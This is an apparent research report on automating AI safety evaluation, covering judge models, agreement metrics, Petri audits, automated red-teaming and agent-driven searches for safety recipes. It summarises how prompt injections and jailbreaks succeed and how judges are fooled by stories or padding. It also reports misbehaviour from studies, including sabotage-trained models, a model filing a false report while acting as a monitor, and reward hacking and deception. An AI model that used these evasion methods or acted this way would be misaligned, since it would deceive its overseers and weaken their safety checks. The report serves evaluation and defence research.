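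*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. A company training an AI to make money could start with a virtual trading account, move to a real one, and later let the AI try to raise the value of a whole business. Each step gives more direct evidence and carries more risk, but the company could survive a failure at any of them. Griffin doubts that alignment has an equally safe series of steps, and thinks this depends partly on whether AI improves gradually enough for lessons from one model to apply to the next.

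The outer loop exists for current models. Anthropic saw Mythos Preview misbehave in monitored use and could learn from it, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in today's models is often easy to catch. The delay calculated here is therefore the main problem for developers now. The missing feedback that Bowkis and colleagues describe would matter more as models became capable enough for a single failure to be catastrophic.

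Developers who cannot shorten a slow test can still choose more carefully which recipes to test. *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a contribution to an online debate about AI timelines, accepts that the slowest step can hold back a whole process but notes that an excellent choice of experiments can partly make up for it. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast whether a recipe will work, so that developers can save expensive tests for the most promising ones. The forecasting model would need data from past tests, but a developer running a four-week test on one finalist at a time would produce only about a dozen results a year.

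## Model judges in place of human graders

In Ofcom's worked example, people would need about 167 hours to read 10,000 answers from one chatbot. A developer who wants a safety score for every recipe can't wait that long, so a judge model usually reads the answers instead.

### How a judge turns transcripts into a rate

Bloom, an open-source tool that Anthropic researchers released in December 2025, is a typical example. The developer describes a behaviour in words, such as going along with a user's delusions. One model invents scenarios and plays the user, then a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). Scores of 7 or more count as occurrences, and the elicitation rate is the share of transcripts that score that high.

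Other judges answer yes or no. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests web-search agents by adding one unreliable page to their search results. For each test case, a model writes a checklist of what an unsafe answer would contain, and the judge decides whether the agent's answer matches it. The attack success rate is the share of answers that match.

Two of the researchers each labelled 200 of these answers by hand. One took about 8 hours and the other about 5, and both reported fatigue. At that pace, a person would take between 22 and 36 hours to label the 900 answers that one agent produces in the full test.

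A model judge saves only the work of reading conversations. A person or another model still has to produce a conversation in which the failure happens. Gupta and colleagues kept the same judge and changed the model that conducted the conversations. For one trait they had planted, the gap in scores between the model with the trait and an ordinary model was about 6 points with most conversation partners but about 1 point with GPT-5. GPT-5's conversations barely brought out the trait, so the judge had little to detect.

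### Measuring agreement

Suppose an expert and a judge score the same five transcripts on Bloom's scale.

| Transcript | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's score | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Judge's score | 5 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

With the threshold at 7, the expert flags D and E, and the judge flags C, D and E. They give the same verdict on four of the five transcripts, so their percentage agreement is 80 per cent.

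F1 ignores the transcripts that both consider safe. It depends on the number of failures the judge catches ($TP$), the false alarms it raises ($FP$) and the failures it misses ($FN$):

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN} = \frac{2\times 2}{2\times 2 + 1 + 0} = 0.8$$

Spearman correlation compares only the order of the scores. The judge's order matches the expert's except that A and B have swapped places. If $d$ is the difference between a transcript's two ranks and $n$ is the number of transcripts, then

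$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\times 2}{5\times 24} = 0.9$$

A Spearman correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order. The judge in this example scores every transcript too high, which raises the elicitation rate from 40 to 60 per cent but does not change the Spearman correlation.

Percentage agreement is misleading when failures are rare. If 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain a failure, and a judge catches four of them and wrongly flags six safe ones, it agrees with the expert on 98.8 per cent of transcripts but misses most of the failures. A program that marked every transcript safe would score higher, at 99 per cent. On F1, the judge scores 0.4 and the program 0. On Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, the judge scores 0.39 and the program 0. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria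 and Harm Categories* (2026) found high raw agreement among judges that gave nearly every answer the same label, and recommends measures like kappa for this reason.

False alarms also limit what a judge can measure. When Dong and colleagues ran their agents without the unreliable page, the judge still marked an average of 0.81 per cent of the answers unsafe, and they acknowledge that all of these could be judging errors. At that false-alarm rate, a developer looking for a failure that occurs in 0.01 per cent of transcripts would get about 100 real cases and about 8,100 false ones per million transcripts. Checking the false ones by hand would take 270 hours at two minutes each.

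### Validation studies

After settling the judge's instructions, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 models score them. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had the highest Spearman correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. Both models had an advantage because the researchers had refined the instructions by studying those two models' mistakes. The sample is also small, with three or four transcripts for each of 12 behaviours, and the 95 per cent interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.93.

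In a second check, Gupta and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to behave in ten odd ways and compared each instructed model with an uninstructed version over 50 conversations. Bloom's scores clearly separated the two for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, because the uninstructed model promoted itself about as much. This is good evidence that Bloom detects large differences, though recipes usually differ by much less.

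Dong and colleagues' two human labellers agreed on 96 per cent of the 200 answers. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, agreed with one labeller on 96 per cent and with the other on 98 per cent. The three agents that supplied the answers failed about 87 per cent of the time in the main experiment. If they failed as often in this sample, a program that marked every answer unsafe would have agreed with the labellers about 87 per cent of the time. The judge's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would still be high, at about 0.8 to 0.9. Five different judges then graded another 500 answers, and their attack success rates ranged from 45.0 to 47.6 per cent.

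The checklist probably explains much of this success. Dong and colleagues planted the bad information themselves, so the judge only had to look for something specific. Judges do less well when the question requires expertise. For *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 transcripts for how well the model defended against misuse and 50 responses for how harmful they were. The judge's Spearman correlation with their average was 0.777 for defence and 0.627 for harm. It scored the model's defences 23.8 points too high, and the error was largest for the transcripts that the experts considered most unsafe.

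Model judges can be more lenient or stricter than clinicians. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), the most common disagreement was that the clinicians rated a response as best practice while the judge rated it as potentially very harmful.

### How far human disagreement limits the comparison

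If experts disagree, no judge can match all of them. *FUSE* treats the experts' agreement with each other as a ceiling on the judge's agreement with them. This is roughly right, although a judge can agree with one person more closely than two people agree with each other, as happened in Dong and colleagues' comparison.

A standard result from test theory gives a more exact ceiling. Let $r$ be the reliability of one expert's scores, where 1 means that all experts give identical scores. The average of $k$ experts has reliability

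$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

and no judge should be expected to correlate with that average by more than $\sqrt{r_k}$. The *FUSE* experts had reliabilities of 0.912 for defence and 0.853 for harm, which puts the ceilings at about 0.98 and 0.97. Disagreement among the experts therefore explains very little of the judge's shortfall.

The ceiling on a judge's correlation with human graders can be much lower. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 model responses to mental health questions. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the qualities they rated, so even the best possible judge would correlate with their average rating at only about 0.48 to 0.75. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that they had different views of good care, such as how directive a model should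 be. If so, averaging ratings from more psychiatrists would give a more stable score but wouldn't settle which view is right, and a developer would have to choose a standard before testing whether a judge meets it.

### Judges under new styles and attacks

Developers often check a judge on one set of responses and then use it on models that write differently. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when only the style changes. A model rewrote 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. A person then labelled the rewritten responses without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched almost perfectly.

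The judges were less consistent. One built for HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, missed 12 per cent of the harmful responses in their original form and 36 per cent when they were rewritten as stories. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four on the original text, missed 2 per cent of the originals and 12 per cent of the stories. When Eiras and colleagues put harmless text before and after each response, WildGuard missed every harmful one.

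*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) uses a similar test for judges that choose the safer of two answers. Each pair is an answer and a copy of it with an irrelevant addition, so the right verdict is always a tie. An apologetic opening alone could shift the judges' preferences by up to 98 per cent, according to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026).

*A Coin Flip for Safety* is the largest test of model judges on responses to attacks, with 6,642 human labels covering four models and five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four widely used judges were only slightly more accurate than chance. Accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic, and no single factor explained the variation. The HarmBench judge correctly judged 45 per cent of one model's answers to plain requests and 58 per cent of another's.

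This result makes the judges look worse than they would in ordinary use, because the researchers saved labour by labelling only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The four judges are also older open models, and the human labellers graded whether the model complied, regardless of whether its instructions would have worked. The study is better evidence about difficult cases than about a current judge's overall accuracy.

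Difficult cases can still determine the score because some attacks make so many attempts. Best-of-N, for example, varies a request at random up to 10,000 times and counts as successful if the judge flags any response. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, those attempts would produce about ten false successes. In one comparison in the paper, Best-of-N appeared to be the strongest attack before the researchers corrected for false alarms and was the weakest afterward.

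Using several judges is of limited help because they tend to make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviours on which the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. This may be partly because judges respond to the same surface features. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' verbosity ratings correlated with response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

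### Agreement on transcripts and agreement on recipes

These validation studies mostly test whether a judge grades individual responses correctly. A search depends on how well the judge ranks recipes, and a judge can do well at one task and badly at the other.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula that explains why. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of attacks that succeed, $TPR$ the share of real successes that the judge flags, and $FPR$ the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags. On average, the judge will report a rate of

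$$TPR\cdot\alpha + FPR\,(1-\alpha)$$

If a judge misses harmful responses at the same rate for every recipe, and flags harmless ones at the same rate for every recipe, the harm rate it reports rises linearly with the true rate. The HarmBench judge in Eiras and colleagues' test flagged 88 per cent of harmful responses in their original style and 22 per cent of harmless ones. At those rates, it would flag about 42 per cent of a recipe's responses if 30 per cent were harmful, and 55 per cent if 50 per cent were harmful. Both figures are too high, but the safer recipe still ranks first. Random errors on individual responses also average out as the number of responses grows.

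Suppose the second recipe also leads the model to answer in the form of stories. The same judge flagged 64 per cent of harmful stories and 14 per cent of harmless ones, so it would report the true rate of 50 per cent as 39 per cent. The more dangerous recipe would then look slightly safer than the one with a true rate of 30 per cent. Grading more responses would not correct this error, and would make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

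A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still show a difference between them that doesn't exist. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail half the time and a judge that is right about 80 per cent of each system's responses. The judge labels 46 per cent of the first system's responses as failures and 60 per cent of the second's, because its errors are mostly missed failures on the first and mostly false alarms on the second. They also cite a real case where judges often marked a safe behaviour specific to Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models.

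Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, work out how far a judge can mislead in the worst case. If a judge agrees with the truth on a share $r$ of responses, its reported rate can be off by up to $1-r$ in either direction. It is then certain to rank two models correctly only if their true rates differ by more than $2(1-r)$. At the 96 per cent agreement that Dong and colleagues measured, the required difference is 8 percentage points. To be sure of ranking models 2 points apart, a developer would need agreement above 99 per cent on each model. Real judges will often rank models more reliably than this worst case, but a high agreement rate alone cannot show that they do.

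Evidence on how judges rank models comes mainly from tests of general quality. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 judges' rankings of 63 systems with a ranking based on human votes. The judges that were best at grading single responses were not always best at ranking systems. The form of verdict requested, such as a number or a choice between two answers, mattered nearly as much as which model gave it.

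*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested five newer judges on 4,000 pairs of answers from nine systems, each pair with a vote from a user. All five judges had low agreement with the users on single pairs, with a median kappa of 0.22. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each put 34 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order as the users did, which suggests that many of their disagreements with individual users averaged out. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each matched the users' order on 30 pairs of systems, and GPT-6 Luna matched it on 21, compared with 18 expected from guessing.

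Without human votes, a developer would have had trouble telling these judges apart. Requiring two judges to agree filtered out most of Luna's errors, but it gave a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs of systems on which the voters had a clear preference. Haiku and Flash-Lite each got 22 of the 23 right and were wrong about the same pair, so checking one against the other did not reveal the mistake.

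Even judges that rank systems well may not rank recipes well. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on judging search engines, notes that a high correlation is easier to achieve when the systems vary widely. It leaves open whether judges can detect small differences between versions of one system, as a recipe search requires. None of these studies had experts and a judge rank the same set of models trained with different safety recipes, so there is no direct measurement of how often a judge would pick the recipe experts prefer.

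### When two attack success rates are comparable

Developers also compare their results with published attack success rates, but these rates often measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues consider a comparison fair only if the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate validly measures its quantity.

Many comparisons fail the first condition because the attackers had different numbers of attempts. One study that Chouldechova and colleagues examine reported a success rate of 89 per cent for its own method and 31 per cent for a rival. The study's method produced 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one for grading, while the rival method produced only one. If a request has a 1 per cent chance of working on each attempt, it has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues also took the requests from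 another study and sent each one to a model 50 times without a jailbreak. At least one response succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests. The best jailbreak in that study had reached 88 per cent on the same model.

The number of attempts can change which of two recipes looks safer. Suppose one recipe produces a model that always answers 10 per cent of harmful requests and never answers the rest, and another produces a model with a 2 per cent chance of answering any harmful request on each attempt. With one attempt per request, the success rate is 10 per cent for the first model and 2 per cent for the second. With 50 attempts, the first stays at 10 per cent and the second rises to 64 per cent. A developer therefore has to decide which kind of attacker matters before judging which recipe is safer.

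The second condition fails if the requests aren't harmful or the judge's errors differ between models. One published set of 160 "harmful" requests includes a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the set's ten requests about political activities would clearly break the policy it was meant to test. A model that answered the other nine would get a high attack success rate, even though answering them is reasonable.

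Within a single search, a developer can meet most of these requirements by giving every recipe the same requests, number of attempts, sampling settings and definition of success. Using the same judge for every recipe is not enough, because its errors may depend on how each model writes. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model under test, which requires human labels for some of each model's outputs.

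## Automated testers in place of human red-teamers

Judge models automate only the grading. Developers can also automate the attacks, in three ways that differ in how much human work they replace.

The simplest way to automate red-teaming is to save attacks that worked before and send them to every new model. OpenAI turns data from its human red-teaming campaigns into repeatable tests for later models. People invent each attack once, and software then sends it to each model and grades the response.

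A search program writes new attacks for the particular model it is testing. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe most such programs as a loop. The program proposes attacks, scores how well each one worked, and uses the best to write the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrites the most successful prompts. In another, the program also uses the scores to train the model that writes the attacks.

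An auditor model does more of the planning. It invents the scenario and plays the user, as in Bloom. The best-known tool of this kind is Petri, which AISI adapted for its sabotage tests. Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic later handed it to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so people would see the results as neutral.

### One Petri audit from start to finish

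An audit begins with a seed instruction, a short paragraph that describes the scenario. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* uses a seed about sycophancy as an example. In this seed, the auditor plays a user who is near the start of a manic episode and doesn't realise it, to see whether the model under test will support irrational or destructive plans.

The auditor writes a system message (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and an opening message from a user. For example, the user has been up for two days, wants to empty their savings that night and drive to Nevada, and asks for help planning the trip. The model under test receives only these messages. If a scenario needs tools, such as an email account, the auditor defines them and makes up their results, so no real code runs.

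The auditor reads each of the model's replies and chooses what to do next. If the model urges the user to talk to someone they trust, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try a softer approach, such as asking for ideas for a spontaneous road trip. Only the auditor retains the abandoned branch. The conversation ends when the auditor stops it or it reaches a limit, normally 30 turns.

A judge model then reads the transcript, including the abandoned branches, and scores it from 1 to 10 on each dimension in a list, citing particular messages. In Meridian Labs' example, the tested model gets 6 for unprompted sycophancy because it encouraged the user once the request sounded milder. It gets 4 for concerning behaviour and 1 for evaluation awareness. The judge also rates the audit itself, including whether the scenario was plausible and whether the auditor got stuck in a loop.

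Petri comes with more than 170 seeds and 38 dimensions. Running the full set takes a few hours and a "non-trivial API spend", according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used two auditor models that each ran 181 seeds, producing 362 conversations with every model under test. Three judges scored each conversation, giving 1,086 sets of scores per model.

A model's absolute score means little because it depends on the seeds. A seed set with many opportunities to lie will produce more lies than one with few. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* therefore recommends comparing models on the same dimensions and discarding audits that went wrong. Such comparisons suit a recipe search, which needs only the differences between models.

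### What the average score can hide

Those differences can be too small to see, even between a harmless model and a dangerous one. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and compared them with two versions that had no such training. They ran Petri with the settings Anthropic uses before a release, which produced about 2,100 conversations from 700 seeds. A researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to study the results.

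The researcher identified all five models correctly, but Petri's average scores and written summary revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had almost always detected sabotage in the individual transcripts, but all five models also misbehaved in vaguer ways, and the clear cases were hard to see in the averages. Scoring 9 instead of 2 in one conversation out of 100 raises a model's average by only 0.07.

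The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A search could rank recipes by their worst transcripts instead of their averages, but one of the harmless models also produced an alarming transcript, in which it wrote a false report while acting as a monitor. The test was fairly easy because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. But it was harder than usual in one respect, because the harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models. If they had behaved as well, Petri's averages would have exposed all three saboteurs.

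Results on ordinary fine-tuning are less encouraging. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a complete collection of chats and on three versions cut down in different ways, then ran 1,500 audits on each model. The fine-tuned models' average scores for concerning behaviour ranged from 2.91 to 3.04, compared with 2.82 for the original model. Multiple-choice questions detected changes in behaviour more directly. The paper suggests, without testing the idea, that a short conversation rarely puts a model under enough sustained pressure to bring out a tendency it learned in training.

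A stronger auditor finds much more harmful behavior. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes a specially trained auditor that works with real programming agents and real tools. On a scale of harm and risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.0 under Petri and 82.1 under ANCHOR. Giving Petri the same tasks and a better auditor model did not close the gap. However, all models scored between 72.3 and 82.8 under ANCHOR, a much narrower range than Petri's 13 to 56. An auditor's success against every model is good evidence of danger, but such an auditor may be less useful for choosing between safety training recipes.

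Petri's invented settings are another weakness. Anthropic made them more realistic in the second version by hiding opportunities to misbehave among mundane details. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because some of them never noticed the opportunity. A lower score may therefore mean that a model is safer or only that it missed the opportunity. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) relies less on invented settings by starting each audit from a real coding session.

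### Defences that pass recorded attacks and fail new ones

Recorded attacks are cheaper than audits, but they can make a recipe look far better than it is. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, including warnings added to the prompt, training on known attacks, and filters on inputs or outputs. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences. Using attacks that adapted to each defence, they raised the rate above 90 per cent for most of the 12.

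One comparison by Nasr and colleagues closely resembles a choice between two recipes. Meta SecAlign is a version of the Llama 3.3 70B model with extra training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. The researchers tested the original model and Meta SecAlign, each on its own and with each of seven added defences. The table shows each model's average results over these eight set-ups.

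| Model | Success rate of a recorded attack | Success rate of a search program |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 91% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 3% | 89% |

The extra training looks like a large success against the recorded attack but shows almost no benefit against the search program. The program did typically need two to six times as many attempts to break the trained model, which would matter against an attacker who can make only a few.

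Nasr and colleagues' figures also show roughly how well recorded attacks track adaptive ones. The Spearman correlation between their success rates is about 0.75 across all 32 combinations of four models and eight set-ups. Much of that correlation comes from differences between models, since GPT-5 Mini resisted both kinds of attack better than the others. The recorded attack never succeeded against 12 of the combinations, so it could not rank them, while the search program's success rates against those 12 ranged from 47 to 89 per cent.

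### People against programs

A search program is also a proxy, and the standard for judging it is what skilled people can do. The largest comparison appears to favour the programs. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 public challenges, most of which involved getting a protected model to reveal a secret. Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5 per cent of the challenges they tried, while those who worked by hand solved 47.6 per cent. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges.

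Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual ones. People chose their own methods, so those who wrote programs may have been more skilled or more determined, and someone who typed a few prompts and gave up counted as a manual failure. Manual successes took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones, although Mulla and colleagues note that people don't bother to automate easy challenges.

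Automated and human attacks also succeeded in different ways. One program made 613 failed requests to a database assistant before a slightly misspelled word got through. A person working on another challenge succeeded on the 12th attempt by presenting the request as a riddle. Mulla and colleagues suggest having people find promising ideas and using programs to try variations, but users who mixed the two methods solved fewer challenges (63.1 per cent) than those who only automated (76.9 per cent).

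Nasr and colleagues made a more closely matched comparison. They held a competition with more than 500 participants and prizes of $14,600 for the top seven, plus $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted. The program, with up to 800 attempts at each scenario, succeeded on 69 per cent.

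The program had one run per scenario, whereas there were many human testers. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75 per cent, about two scenarios more than the program, and the program beat the other two people. Nasr and colleagues expect several independent runs to improve the program's result. They saw no completely new strategy among its attacks, which mostly used known tricks such as disguises, unusual formats and other languages.

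By 2026 a stronger program had produced the opposite result. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained against its own models. In a rerun of a 2025 prompt-injection test, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13 per cent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*. GPT-Red wrote new attacks for each scenario, while the human attacks came from the original test, so if the rerun used newer target models, the human red-teamers had no chance to adapt to them.

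The studies conflict partly because they count success differently. Nasr and colleagues measured whether anyone in a group broke a scenario, while GPT-Red's figures are averages over attacks. If each person had an independent 13 per cent chance of breaking a scenario, a group of 30 would have a 98 per cent chance of at least one success. OpenAI says GPT-Red's result does not mean it is better than people in general. The result is still strong evidence that a program can now beat typical human attacks on a well-defined task.

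Other comparisons also found automated testers faster. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites AIRTBench, a set of 70 challenges. The best models solved 61 per cent of them and were more than 5,000 times as efficient as human operators on difficult challenges.

### Automated attacks during development

Speed matters most while a developer is still changing the model. While developing Gemini 2.5 in 2025, Google had other Gemini models attack it and used judges' scores to improve the attacks. Google's policy experts and other staff supplied much of the guidance on what to look for. The system produced thousands of useful examples an hour, which could go into new tests and training data. Google says this significantly shortened the time from discovering a problem to fixing it, but does not say by how much.

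Google's results also show that one attacker is not enough to rank models. A program that adds random text to a request and keeps whatever helps succeeded in 4.2 per cent of attacks against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 63.8 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A program that invents natural-language scenarios succeeded in 53.6 per cent of attacks against Flash and 30.8 per cent against Pro. A search that tested models with only one of these programs could choose the wrong recipe for resisting the other.

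Chance can also mislead a developer. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) ran a search program against GPT-4o-mini 28 times and found that changing only the random seed could change the outcome eightfold. They recommend averaging over several seeds, which multiplies the cost.

Developers can usually afford automated testing. *AutoPI* (2026) compares four attack programs on prompt injection against a mid-sized open model. They used between 29 and more than 220 GPU-hours, which would cost from about $73 to more than $550 at the $2.50 an hour given earlier. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports generating successful attacks on a software agent for no more than 10 cents each. At that price, 500 attacks would cost at most $50, which would buy about half an hour of an expert's time at the rate OpenAI reportedly paid for testing GPT-4.

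A developer can also train a model to resist the attacker. According to The Next Web, more than 90 per cent of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on GPT-5, but fewer than 23 per cent worked on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained against GPT-Red. This is a real improvement against one very capable attacker, but people or programs that attack differently would have to test GPT-5.6 to show how much of the improvement carries over.

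### Harms that nobody put on the list

In all of these comparisons, someone first decides which harms count. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) accepts that programs search a fixed list of harms better than people do, but argues that searching harder cannot reveal harms missing from the list. Gaikwad compares this to the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen. Manufacturers calibrated it mostly on light-skinned people, and it missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. Repeating the calibration on the same kind of people would not have exposed the problem.

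Gaikwad tested the idea by sending harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English, but it gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests (9.3 per cent) in the other five languages, which testing only in English would have missed.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The 375 requests are the same 75 machine-translated into five languages, and a small judge model graded the answers without native speakers checking its grades. The tested model is also small and fairly old. But it gave unsafe answers in all five languages, and Gaikwad expects that requests written by native speakers, with local slang and political references, would expose more.

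CSET likewise points out that people using automated red-teaming tools must still decide what kinds of failure to test for. Developers can add to the list after release, when users report problems. Gaikwad thinks this helps, but notes that the main records of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so they are likely to miss the same harms.

The best reply is that an auditor model does not need a precise list of what to look for. Anthropic ran Petri's original 111 seeds on 14 models, and several of them tried to report wrongdoing by the fictional organisations they worked for. Anthropic already knew about this behaviour, but did not expect what it saw in follow-up tests, where models sometimes tried to report plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes other agents that uncovered hidden goals in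 models during testing.

There is also some evidence that broad instructions work. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave one attacking model 45 versions of its instructions and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Very general descriptions of a harm, such as "physical harm", and very specific ones both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Including a definition of the harm lowered the success rate.

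However, Feffer and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded, and a person had named the area of harm in every version. They conclude that whoever writes the instructions decides the range of harms an exercise can find. Gaikwad says the objection would fail if an automated attacker with an English-centred list found local harms as often as local people do. No study has made that comparison. Auditors have found unexpected behaviour within scenarios that people thought of, but this doesn't show that they can find harms missing from the list.

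Once someone has noticed a gap, automation can make it cheap to test. Gaikwad's six-language experiment took about two hours on a laptop. A developer could pay people from different countries and professions to propose new harms every few months, and use automated tests to check every recipe for those harms in between.

### Cost and measured agreement

No study has had both expert red-teamers and an automated tester rank the same set of models trained with different safety recipes, so the agreement figures below come from other comparisons.

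| Substitute | Cost | Time | Reference judgment | Measured agreement | Known blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded attacks | Almost nothing on a small model | About 2 hours on a laptop for 600 answers (Gaikwad) | A search program's success rate (Nasr and colleagues) | Correlation of about 0.75 over 32 combinations. **Agreement with experts on recipes: not measured** | New attacks, and languages or harms outside the collection |
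| Search programs | About $73 to more than $550 (*AutoPI*) | 29 to more than 220 GPU-hours, which several GPUs can share | Success by any human competitor (Nasr and colleagues) | Broke 69% of the scenarios that people broke. **Agreement with experts on recipes: not measured** | Harms outside the chosen goal, other styles of attack, and luck in a single run |
| Petri's scores and summary | API fees, with no standard total | A few hours | Which models had sabotage training (Treutlein and colleagues) | Exposed 1 of 3 saboteurs. **Agreement with experts on recipes: not measured** | Rare failures lost in averages, long tasks, and harms that no seed suggests |
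| Petri with a person reading the worst transcripts | API fees and 2 hours of a researcher's time | A few hours, plus the reading | Which models had sabotage training (Treutlein and colleagues) | Identified all 5 models correctly. **Agreement with experts on recipes: not measured** | Models that hide their behaviour, and harms that no seed suggests |

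## Automated searches for safety recipes run on quick scores

AI agents already use automated tests like these to search for safety recipes. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that, with little human help, fine-tunes a model to reduce a chosen safety failure. Five months later, in August 2026, Chen and colleagues published a study in which agents tried more than 1,600 recipes against ten failures. The researchers also tested the winning recipes on measures that the agents had not optimised, so the study gives some rare evidence of how well a quick score predicts a slower one.

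Each search targeted one failure in one small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours, with about 30 minutes of training per recipe. They could use almost any training method, but a monitoring model rejected recipes that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The last column of the table gives the headroom closed, which is the recipe's improvement as a share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score.

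| Failure | What the model does | Recipes tried | Headroom closed by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when pressured | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it reads | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 152 | 67% |
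| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 188 | 39% |
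| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user | 221 | 26% |

These percentages don't show which failures are easiest to fix in general, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and Chen and colleagues picked the model with the most room to improve for each failure.

The agents mostly refined published methods. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their recipes trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues also ran restricted versions of this search to see which part of a recipe mattered most. Agents limited to supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6.0 per cent of the headroom with public data and 4.5 per cent with data they could build themselves. Allowing one extra loss term, which trains the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, raised the best result to 18.7 per cent. The training objective mattered much more than the data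 here, although each version ran only once.

### Combining several benchmarks into one score

For each failure, the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks together. The jailbreak benchmarks, for example, disguised harmful requests in three ways: with a string of added text, with a role-play character, and by rewording the request. If $s$ is the trained model's score on a benchmark, $s_0$ is the original model's score and 1 is a perfect score, the headroom closed is

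$$c = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half its headroom. The overall score is the geometric mean of these $n$ values, which is the $n$th root of their product.

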